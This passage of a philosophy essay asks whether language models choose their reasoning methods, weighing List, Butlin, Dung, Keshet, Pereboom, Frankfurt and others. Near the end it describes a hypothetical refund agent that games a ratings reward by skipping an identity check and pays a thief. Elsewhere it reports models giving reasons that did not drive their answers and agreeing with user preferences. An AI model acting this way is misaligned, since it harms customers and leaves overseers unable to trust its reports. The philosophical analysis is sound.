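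List has also relaxed his test. In the first version of the essay, he required that viewing the system as an agent be "explanatorily indispensable", but by the August 2025 version he required only "good explanatory reasons". The difference matters for language models because future research might explain each change of route by a few internal mechanisms. Talk of choice would then no longer be indispensable, though it might still be useful. It would be odd if better science could take away a model's ability to choose. List describes a way to avoid this result, which is to treat a good explanation as evidence of agency instead of its definition.

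According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela applied the three conditions to two agents built on language models and concluded that both meet all three. His conclusion is about whole agents pursuing goals, and it doesn't apply to everything such an agent does. When Qwen3-32B failed to reason in Spanish, its habit of opening with "Okay" explained much of the failure, and assuming that it preferred English would have added nothing to the explanation. List's test can therefore give different results for different behaviours of the same model.

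### How little an agent needs

Other philosophers have asked what minimum requirements an agent must meet. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from a theory by Fred Dretske. In one example, a bird has an internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and it learns to peck at them when in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is an action. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label photographs, meets the same conditions, but he thinks it implausible that AlexNet pursues a goal.

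His solution is to add that an agent must behave instrumentally, which means producing outputs because of what they lead to later. Q-learning, a form of reward training, shows how a system can learn to do this. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that dividing a range into blocks earns nothing at once but leads to a state worth 0.9, and that the current estimate for this step is 0.5. With no discount, the expression equals 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the estimate rises. The step becomes more attractive because of where it leads.

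GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, keeps no such estimates and gives every token in a chain the same advantage. Over many chains it still reinforces steps that tend to lead to right answers, and each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. There is therefore a good case that a reward-trained reasoning model is a minimal agent by Butlin's standard. The same case can't be made for a model trained only to imitate traces, because its training inputs came from the examples and didn't depend on what it would have written. Two models could then write the same trace, including the same switch from Route A to Route B, and only one would be an agent. Someone who cares about what a system can do now, rather than how it was trained, will find that hard to accept.

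Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as independent of whether a system evolved or was designed, and measures it along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A chatbot that waits for a prompt and only returns text scores low on autonomy and efficacy, though an agent with tools scores higher on efficacy. Two of Dung's distinctions are directly relevant to choosing a route.

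Psychologists distinguish habitual control from goal-directed control. A habitual system has learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations, while a goal-directed system represents what its actions lead to and how valuable those outcomes are, and uses both to decide what to do. Researchers test for the difference in animals with outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the rat presses less before it has had a chance to learn that pressing is no longer rewarding. An experimenter could run a similar test on a model by telling it that the reader already has the counts of multiples of 3, 5 and 15 and needs only the total. A model that still counts in blocks is probably following a habit.

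Dung also distinguishes acting for reasons from goal-directed control. Dung reports Butlin's later claim that a system acts for reasons if it learns how its actions change the world and uses this knowledge to pursue valuable outcomes, but thinks this amounts only to goal-directed control. Dung proposes that a system has intentional agency if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether a reason can belong to a system in less sophisticated ways. Butlin's standard corresponds roughly to selection that responds to reasons, and Dung's to selection that a system can revise as its own.

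*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that systems without a model of their environment can have fast, habitual intentions, as people often do. A mathematician who subtracts the overlap out of habit, without considering alternatives, still adds and subtracts on purpose. But she could probably have stopped and used another method if someone had given her a reason to, while a system with a fixed rule couldn't.

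Many critics of machine agency object that a system's goals come from outside it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency partly because pre-programmed objectives rigidly constrain them. This objection has less force against the choice of a route. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people mostly set the goals of AI systems, but note that the systems have some freedom in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. A driverless taxi, for example, chooses the streets to a destination its passenger specifies. Likewise, a model that receives the divisibility question from a user may still have to choose a method for answering it.

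van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a different condition. They describe agents as systems that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends partly on what that individual has learned and achieved over time. They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents in this sense. A model that starts every conversation from the same parameters has little history of its own beyond the current text. If it failed with Route A on earlier problems, kept a record and therefore avoided Route A later, it would come closer.

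### The argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no system of the current kind makes choices in the sense that matters for responsibility. His argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about things for the agent itself, and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
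3. Agency of this kind is the form of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.

It follows that these systems are not morally responsible. Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models. In his view, they select statistically among possible continuations and never recognise a reason as a reason.

The premise about moral responsibility doesn't help much in deciding whether a system chooses its route, because someone can choose Route B over Route A even though nobody would praise or blame them for it. List separates choice from moral responsibility, and says that responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought, which animals probably lack. Keshet's conclusion could be true even if models choose their methods in a sense that doesn't require moral responsibility.

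The premise about intentionality relies on a contrast between people and thermometers. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, and the thought means something to that person, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature only malfunctions, and its reading means something only to its users. Companies are a difficult case for this contrast. They make commitments and people hold them to account, but it is doubtful that a commitment means anything to a company beyond what it means to its staff. List regards companies as agents that can choose. Keshet could answer that a company's commitments get their meaning from its members, which a language model doesn't have.

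Keshet's account of free will doesn't require indeterminism, and he says it is compatible with compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. He argues that compatibilists require control that responds to reasons, and that transformers have only statistical correlations. The best reply is that reasons and correlations describe a system at different levels. A neuroscientist could describe a person's decision as electrochemical signals without mentioning reasons, and the person might still have responded to some. One can test whether a system's route changes when the reasons change, as with the ranges in the table.

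Keshet's answer to functionalists has a similar weakness. Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it a belief or an intention. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists usually count internal organisation as part of the causal role, so they can accept that two systems with the same outputs differ in their mental states. To refute them, Keshet would have to show that the system lacks the right organisation or that having it would not be enough.

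The premise about transformers rests partly on how they learn. Keshet writes that models learn to predict the next token of human text and that "sampling is not used during training". This is accurate for the initial training on text and for supervised fine-tuning, but not for reward training, which uses attempts sampled from the model. For mathematics, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so the training signal includes a form of truth. This removes one of Keshet's reasons but doesn't refute his conclusion, because rewarding correct answers doesn't establish that they mean anything to the model.

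He also says that reasoning systems select among alternatives by likelihood, consistency or an external score. That describes majority voting well, because the code that counts the answers doesn't compare the methods that produced them. It fits less well when a model switches from one method to another within a single trace, because no outside procedure compares the two.

Keshet is right that sampling a token at random adds unpredictability but doesn't make anyone the author of the result. List agrees that we shouldn't look for free will in randomness, and thinks a predictable choice can be a real one. For example, his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know what he likes. So a model that takes Route B every time, for good reason, would be a better candidate for a chooser than one that alternates at random.

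Keshet's most persuasive observation about commitment is that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Many models will also recommend whichever of Route A and Route B the user seems to prefer. In the tests of written traces, models often gave reasons that had not influenced their answers. These behaviors are evidence that those models lack a stable standpoint, but they don't show that the architecture makes one impossible.

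### Do people choose their thoughts?

Keshet compares models with people who deliberate, weigh reasons and make up their minds. Galen Strawson argues in his 2003 article "Mental Ballistics" that people control much less of their thinking than this. In his view, we can set our minds to a question and bring our attention back when it wanders, but the thoughts that then come are not things we do. Someone who wonders how to count multiples of 3 and 5 can concentrate and wait, but can't make the idea of using blocks occur to them.

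Strawson supports this with a regress:

1. To choose to think a particular thought, a person must already have it in mind as an option.
2. To have it in mind is already to think it.
3. That earlier thinking was either unchosen or chosen, and if chosen, the person must have had the thought in mind earlier still.
4. Nobody's thinking goes back for ever, so the thought must first have come unchosen.

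The regress does seem to rule out choosing an idea before having it, since nobody picks the block method from a list of ideas they have not yet had. But a person who has already thought of both Route A and Route B can choose between them without setting off the regress, even though they did not choose to have either idea.

Strawson could answer that the verdict "blocks are easier here" also comes to people without their choosing it. It probably does, since people can't decide to find a method easier than it seems to them. But an action can have parts that nobody chooses separately. People raise their arms without selecting which muscle fibres to use. If the verdict depends on the merits of the routes and the person acts on it, requiring them to choose the verdict too sets a standard that no choice could meet.

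Christopher Peacocke defends a broader account of mental action. He counts judging, deciding and calculating as things we do, and holds that we are aware of doing them in a distinctive way. Defenders of mental action can also point out that a person can try to do something without having a full description of the result in advance. Someone trying to remember a name doesn't yet have it in mind, but they succeed when it comes to them. Finding a method could be an action in the same way.

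Each token a model produces follows from the text so far. If Strawson is right, much the same is true of human thoughts, so this can't show that people choose how they reason and models don't. To judge whether a model chooses, we should look for whatever keeps its reasoning directed at the question, compares methods once they are available, and brings the reasoning back after a digression. If Peacocke is right, a model might also need to be aware of its own reasoning as something it does, and the evidence that models have this awareness is weak.

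Strawson's Basic Argument is another regress, this time about responsibility. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada summarises it as the claim that a person is responsible for acting on certain desires only if they are also responsible for having those desires. Sripada aims to reach a similar conclusion about reward-trained agents without the regress. If an agent's reward favours cheese over grapes, and it acts knowingly and without error, it can't select the grapes. Adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable.

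That constraint applies to goals more than to routes. If a reward for correct answers corresponds to the cheese, and Route A and Route B are equally reliable ways to reach it, a competent agent could take either. If Route B fails more often, the agent can't knowingly prefer it, but a person who wanted the right answer would avoid it too. Whether training gives a system aims that count as its own is a separate problem.

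### Agency and consciousness

None of these tests measures consciousness in the sense philosophers usually discuss, which is that there is something it is like to be the system. List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, since a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. Dung also defines agency without reference to consciousness, but leaves open whether some kinds of agency require it in practice.

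*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites research in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. This is evidence about how people use the term, so it doesn't show that a system must be conscious to compare two ways of counting. It is less clear whether Keshet requires consciousness. He stays neutral on what intentionality is made of, but he requires thoughts to be meaningful for the system itself and mentions the lack of evidence for a first-person perspective. If that perspective means consciousness, tests of how a model selects its route can't show that the model meets his requirement.

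### A model that changes its method

Suppose a model has to count the integers from 8 to 157 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It begins with Route A, then writes that 150 consecutive numbers make ten full blocks of 15, switches to Route B and answers 70. The accounts would require different evidence to show that the model chose to switch, or that it is an agent at all.

| Account | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
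| --- | --- | --- |
| Dennett | Attributing goals and beliefs predicts its routes on many new ranges | A simple habit predicts them just as well |
| List | Changing what the model represents about the range changes the route, under many wordings | The route depends on low-level details such as the opening word |
| Butlin | Training rewarded the model for where its own steps led | The model only imitated traces that contained such switches |
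| Dung | It drops Route B when its reason for using it no longer holds, and can reject a bad reason it gave | Its reasons have no effect on the route |
| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Its own earlier failures with Route A affect what it does now | Nothing that happened to this particular system makes a difference |
| Keshet | It stands by its method and can answer for it as its own, which he thinks current systems can't do | It defends whichever method the user prefers |
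| Strawson | It keeps to the question and returns to it after digressions | Nothing directs the reasoning, and the new method is only the next thing to appear |

A single trace can't show whether a system meets any of the requirements in these rows. Butlin's depends on the training history, and testing the others requires comparing many attempts or changing the model's internal states.

Some of the experiments already described bear on these requirements. After reward training, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" much more often after an arithmetic error than after a correct passage. An error is a good reason to reconsider, so the model was responding to reasons to some extent, though with many false alarms. In the problem about binary digits, the written switch to decimal numbers affected the outcome. But the first experiment measured hesitation, not a change of method, and the second didn't vary the reasons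 for preferring one method over another. The experiments are therefore evidence of selection that responds to reasons, but only for some models and some kinds of reason.

There is less evidence that models represent and revise a route as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 didn't match the computation researchers traced. The network may still have represented its method, since a system might represent a method well enough to control it and still describe it badly. People also give confident but wrong explanations of how they reached a decision.

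A more direct test would be to find an internal state that seems to represent "I am counting in blocks" and change it while the model works. If the model then changed its method, described the new one correctly and could still return to blocks when given a reason, it would seem much closer to meeting Dung's conditions for acting on reasons. If its description changed but its method didn't, the state would be part of how the model reports its reasoning rather than how it controls it.

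## Whether a trained route can be the system's own

Developers set up the training that gives a model its tendencies, so even a model that switches methods for a good reason may only be doing what they arranged. An early version of this objection dates from the 1840s, when the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

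### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had no reason to expect more from the machines she knew. But he pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could be programmed to imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could too. The argument doesn't show that any machine originates anything.

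He also considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their original work didn't grow from a seed planted by teaching. The same is true of reasoning routes. Most people who count in blocks of 15 learned the trick from someone or adapted it from something they had learned. If a method that came from outside can't be one's own, very few people have methods of their own.

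Turing responded to the claim that machines never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him. He thought the claim falsely assumed that a mind which knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, described a computer's conclusions as the logical consequences of its data and program. Even if that is true of every answer a computer gives, its programmer may not know what the answers will be.

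Turing's discussion of learning is the most relevant to trained models. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought that very many solutions would probably do so. So the teacher's approval doesn't determine which solution the machine finds.

He also noted that when a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information conveyed can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so its accuracy scores carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Much of the content of its routes must have come from elsewhere, mainly from its initial training text and its own attempts.

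Turing described something close to choosing a route. At each stage of a proof, the rules of logic permit many next steps, and a brilliant reasoner chooses better among them than a "footling" one, though both may be sound. Other rules can guide the choice, such as never using a slower method when a quicker one is known. Turing thought a teacher might supply some of these rules and the machine might produce others from experience.

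### Wiener and Samuel on a program that plays checkers

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He based much of his case on IBM's checkers programs. A simple program scores each possible move by factors such as the pieces it would gain, and gives each factor a fixed weight. A learning program uses the same factors but calculates from the record of past games which weights correspond best to winning, so nobody sets the new weights.

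After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control". He also warned that designers cease to understand many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Because machines work much faster than people, designers may understand what a machine was doing only after it has caused harm.

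Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. The extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in.
2. Any intentions the machine seems to have are therefore the programmer's, or they derive from the programmer's intentions by rules that the programmer specified.
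3. To deny this is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel didn't soften much in his later comments on another of Wiener's papers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. Samuel was concerned with where the program's behaviour came from, and Wiener with whether anyone could foresee or understand it. Samuel wrote the rules that produced the learned weights, but he could not have listed the weights in advance. Wiener's evidence is also weaker than his talk of machines escaping control suggests, because a programmer who loses to the machine at checkers can still switch it off.

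Turing had already explained that a machine can learn temporary rules while the rules by which it learns stay fixed. Likewise, a training algorithm stays the same while it changes a model's parameters. Samuel could correctly answer that the temporary rules still derive from the fixed ones.

The weak point in Samuel's argument is his inference that a derived intention can't also belong to the machine. He assumes that a will with a mechanical origin can't be real, which compatibilists deny. Philosophers have since developed arguments that seem to support his side of the dispute, though they are about people.

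### Four cases and a zygote

Derk Pereboom published the best-known of these manipulation arguments in 2001 and later revised it. He uses several versions of a case in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In every version, Plum deliberates, wants to act on the desire that moves him, and would respond to at least some reasons against killing. The versions differ in how he came to reason as he does.

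- In Case 1, neuroscientists use a remote control to make his reasoning selfish just before he decides.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
- In Case 3, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- In Case 4, he had an ordinary upbringing, but earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything he does.

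The argument then has four steps:

1. Plum is not morally responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between neighbouring cases is relevant to his responsibility.
3. He is therefore not responsible in Case 4.
4. If determinism is true, everyone is in the same position as Plum in Case 4, so nobody is morally responsible.

In experiments on language models, pushing a model towards a tool call with an added vector roughly resembles Case 1, while fine-tuning a model only on Route A solutions is more like Case 3. But the neuroscientists in Case 1 interfere with someone who already has a character. Initial training creates a model's own way of reasoning, so there is no earlier one for it to override.

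Alfred Mele's zygote argument (2006) is closer to this situation. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana assembles a human zygote atom by atom. She knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate rationally and perform exactly the action she wants. Mele sets out the argument like this:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for what he does.
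2. An ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe doesn't differ from Ernie's in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility.
3. So in a deterministic universe nobody acts freely or is morally responsible.

Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion. He presents the argument as a serious challenge and remains undecided about compatibilism.

Both arguments concern moral responsibility, and Pereboom means the kind that would make someone deserve blame or praise. He accepts that people deliberate and act for reasons even if they lack this kind of responsibility. His argument, like Keshet's, is therefore compatible with a method being a model's own in a weaker sense.

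### How compatibilists answer

In his 2008 hard-line reply, Michael McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. The two sides dispute whether Plum is responsible in Case 4, so a compatibilist can start there and assume only that he may be. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, he may also be responsible in Case 1, where someone is altering his reasoning by remote control. Many people find that conclusion incredible. A soft-line reply avoids it by finding a relevant difference between the cases, but Pereboom can then try to revise the cases to remove that difference.

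The hard-line reply, applied to a model, implies that being designed doesn't by itself prevent a system from owning its reasoning route. This doesn't show that any existing system owns its route, because the system must still meet whatever conditions we apply to people.

One candidate for those conditions comes from Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people differ from simpler agents in caring about which of their desires move them. One addict takes a drug while wishing that the craving didn't control him, while another is content to have it control him and so acts on a motive he endorses. Frankfurt called a creature with no preferences about its motives a wanton, and a model that follows whichever route has the highest probability would resemble one. How the motive or the endorsement arose is irrelevant on his account, so training can't disqualify a model.

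Critics object that manipulators could implant the endorsement along with the motive, and Pereboom's Plum endorses the desire that moves him. The problem is worse for language models, because developers can easily train one to write "I stand by this method". That sentence would count as endorsement only if it expressed something that influenced which tendencies the model followed, and the experiments on stated reasons don't show that this is generally the case.

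John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do give history a role in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They require that the mechanism behind an action respond to reasons and that it be the agent's own. To respond to reasons, the mechanism must recognise them in a regular, understandable pattern, but there need be only one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to act differently and the mechanism leads the agent to do so for that reason.

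Suppose a model usually takes Route A but can identify ranges that divide evenly into blocks of 15. If the same process sometimes makes it switch to Route B because a range divides evenly, it meets a version of the standard for counting problems. But for moral responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism recognise some moral reasons, and skill at counting isn't evidence that it does.

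On their account, agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see themselves as the source of effects in the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them, and base this view of themselves on evidence. Children typically acquire the view as people react to what they do. A model might only learn to imitate the sentences that express it. The model's beliefs about its own methods may also lack the right basis, as seems to have been the case when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition.

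An agent doesn't have to be human to meet such conditions. The philosopher Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, argues that companies act from "their own reasons-responsive mechanisms", although some critics regard them as puppets of outside forces. Hess considers companies free and responsible even though their founders design those mechanisms. The comparison helps to show that a mechanism can be an agent's own even if someone else designed it, though companies, unlike models, can rely on their members' moral sense.

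### Whether the developers' intention matters

Diana wanted Ernie to perform one particular action, but developers who reward only correct answers may have no reasoning route in mind. That might seem to make the route the model learns more its own.

Pereboom doesn't think intention makes this difference. He imagines replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance and judges that Plum still isn't responsible.

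Fischer also considers intention irrelevant but draws the opposite conclusion. An ordinary couple could have conceived the same zygote without any plan. If that child would be morally responsible as an adult, it is hard to see how someone else's plan thirty years earlier could remove that responsibility.

Most people's judgements seem to depend on intention. In experiments that Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw published in 2015, participants blamed a wrongdoer less when a third party had set up the circumstances intending the wrongful act to happen. This may partly explain why Diana's plan seems to threaten Ernie's freedom more than ordinary causes do, but it doesn't show whether the participants were right.

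A developer's intention matters more when the developer keeps acting on it. Suppose one developer checks a model every week and retrains it whenever it stops using Route B, while another rewards correct answers, releases the model and leaves it alone. Both models may use Route B today. But if the first model found a good reason to change, its developer would reverse the change, so the model's own comparison of the methods would have no lasting effect on its route. The developer's continuing correction reduces the model's control, even though both developers could have started with the same intention.

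### Three ways to arrive at Route B

Imagine three systems that count the numbers from 8 to 157 by Route B, in ten blocks of 15. A developer wrote out every step for the first. The second uses blocks because reasoning chains that used them earned more reward in training. The third considers both methods, notices that the range divides evenly into blocks, and chooses blocks for that reason.

| Account | Developer prescribed the steps | Rewards reinforced the route | System compared the methods |
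| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samuel | The intention is the programmer's | The intention derives from the programmer's | It still derives from the programmer's, because training produced the comparison |
| Pereboom | The system deserves no praise or blame | The same | The same, if factors beyond its control produced the comparison |
| Hard-line reply | Prescription alone doesn't rule out ownership | Neither does training | Neither does training |
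| Frankfurt | The system owns the route only if it endorses the motive behind it | A reward doesn't supply the endorsement | It is a better candidate, but preferring a method isn't yet endorsing a motive |
| Fischer and Ravizza | A fixed script doesn't respond to reasons | It may respond, if the route varies with its merits | It responds, but it must also take responsibility for the mechanism |

Pereboom reaches the same verdict on all three systems, so his argument can't show which has more control over its route. Fischer and Ravizza's account separates them best because it distinguishes a script from a process that would have produced a different route if the range had been different.

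Real systems combine these histories. A model may have learned to compare methods because training rewarded comparisons, just as a school may reward pupils for checking which method is easier. It may also write out a comparison after the network has already settled on a method, in which case the comparison did not affect the choice. A prescribed route can also become a system's own later, as when someone who learned Route A from a teacher examines it, finds it sound and keeps it. How a system acquired a route is therefore poor evidence of whether the route is its own, unless we also know what the system would do if it had reason to change.

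### Who answers for a route nobody prescribed

Ownership is a relation between a system and its route, while accountability, the duty to explain an outcome, put it right or accept a penalty, can fall on someone else. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees freely chose to cause, and dog owners have to pay for harm done by animals that nobody considers morally responsible.

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle refunds and rewards it for high customer ratings. The agent learns to skip the identity check, because customers dislike it, and pays a refund to a thief. Nobody prescribed that route, but the company chose the reward, decided how much testing to do, and could have enforced the check with ordinary code. The company can be accountable for the loss whether or not the agent chose to skip the check.

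In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can nevertheless leave nobody morally responsible. We can set out the argument for this responsibility gap in five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. Some machines learn from experience in ways that their makers and operators can't, in principle, predict or control.
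3. The makers and operators are therefore not responsible for everything those machines do.
4. The machines aren't responsible either.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. Wiener had already described designers who no longer understand how their machines reach conclusions, and his description provides much of the support for the claim about knowledge and control.

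That claim is open to objection because it doesn't separate two kinds of foresight. The company could have predicted that a reward based only on ratings would favour whatever raises ratings, including skipping unpopular checks, even though it couldn't have predicted the exact steps the agent would learn. Being able to foresee that much is often enough to make someone negligent. The gap is then limited to cases where even the type of failure was unforeseeable, and developers who release a system knowing that it will behave unpredictably have at least taken a foreseeable risk.

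Other critics dispute that a machine acts alone. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should understand robots as collaborators of the people who start, supervise and manage them, so responsibility rests mainly with those people. List replies that a system may act as an agent in its own right while it is active, and imagines a military drone that monitors a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Nyholm's argument works well for a chatbot that waits for each message, but it is less convincing for a system like the drone, because the people nominally in charge may supervise it very little.

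Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a gap, arguing that our practices for holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. John Danaher (2022) accepts that gaps exist but argues that some may be welcome, because delegating a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the moral burden of making it. Danaher's suggestion is risky in commercial settings, because companies have an interest in avoiding that burden.

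Keshet holds that responsibility for language models remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. But his argument shows at most that the models aren't responsible, and Matthias would agree with that. The claim that some person must be responsible needs separate support, which could come from what each party controlled. The developer chose the training, the deployer chose the task and the safeguards, and the user chose the request. But for some failures, each party's share may be too small to justify serious blame.

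The law can assign liability without settling who is to blame. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Its preamble says that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under this rule, a company can't escape liability just because a route was emergent. However, the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, and compensation doesn't establish that anyone acted wrongly.

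Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) therefore divide the problem into four gaps: culpability (who deserves blame), moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm in advance). Liability rules do little to secure the forms of accountability that require an explanation. The refund company can repay its customer at once and still be unable to explain why the agent skipped the check, if the agent's trace records only that the request looked routine.
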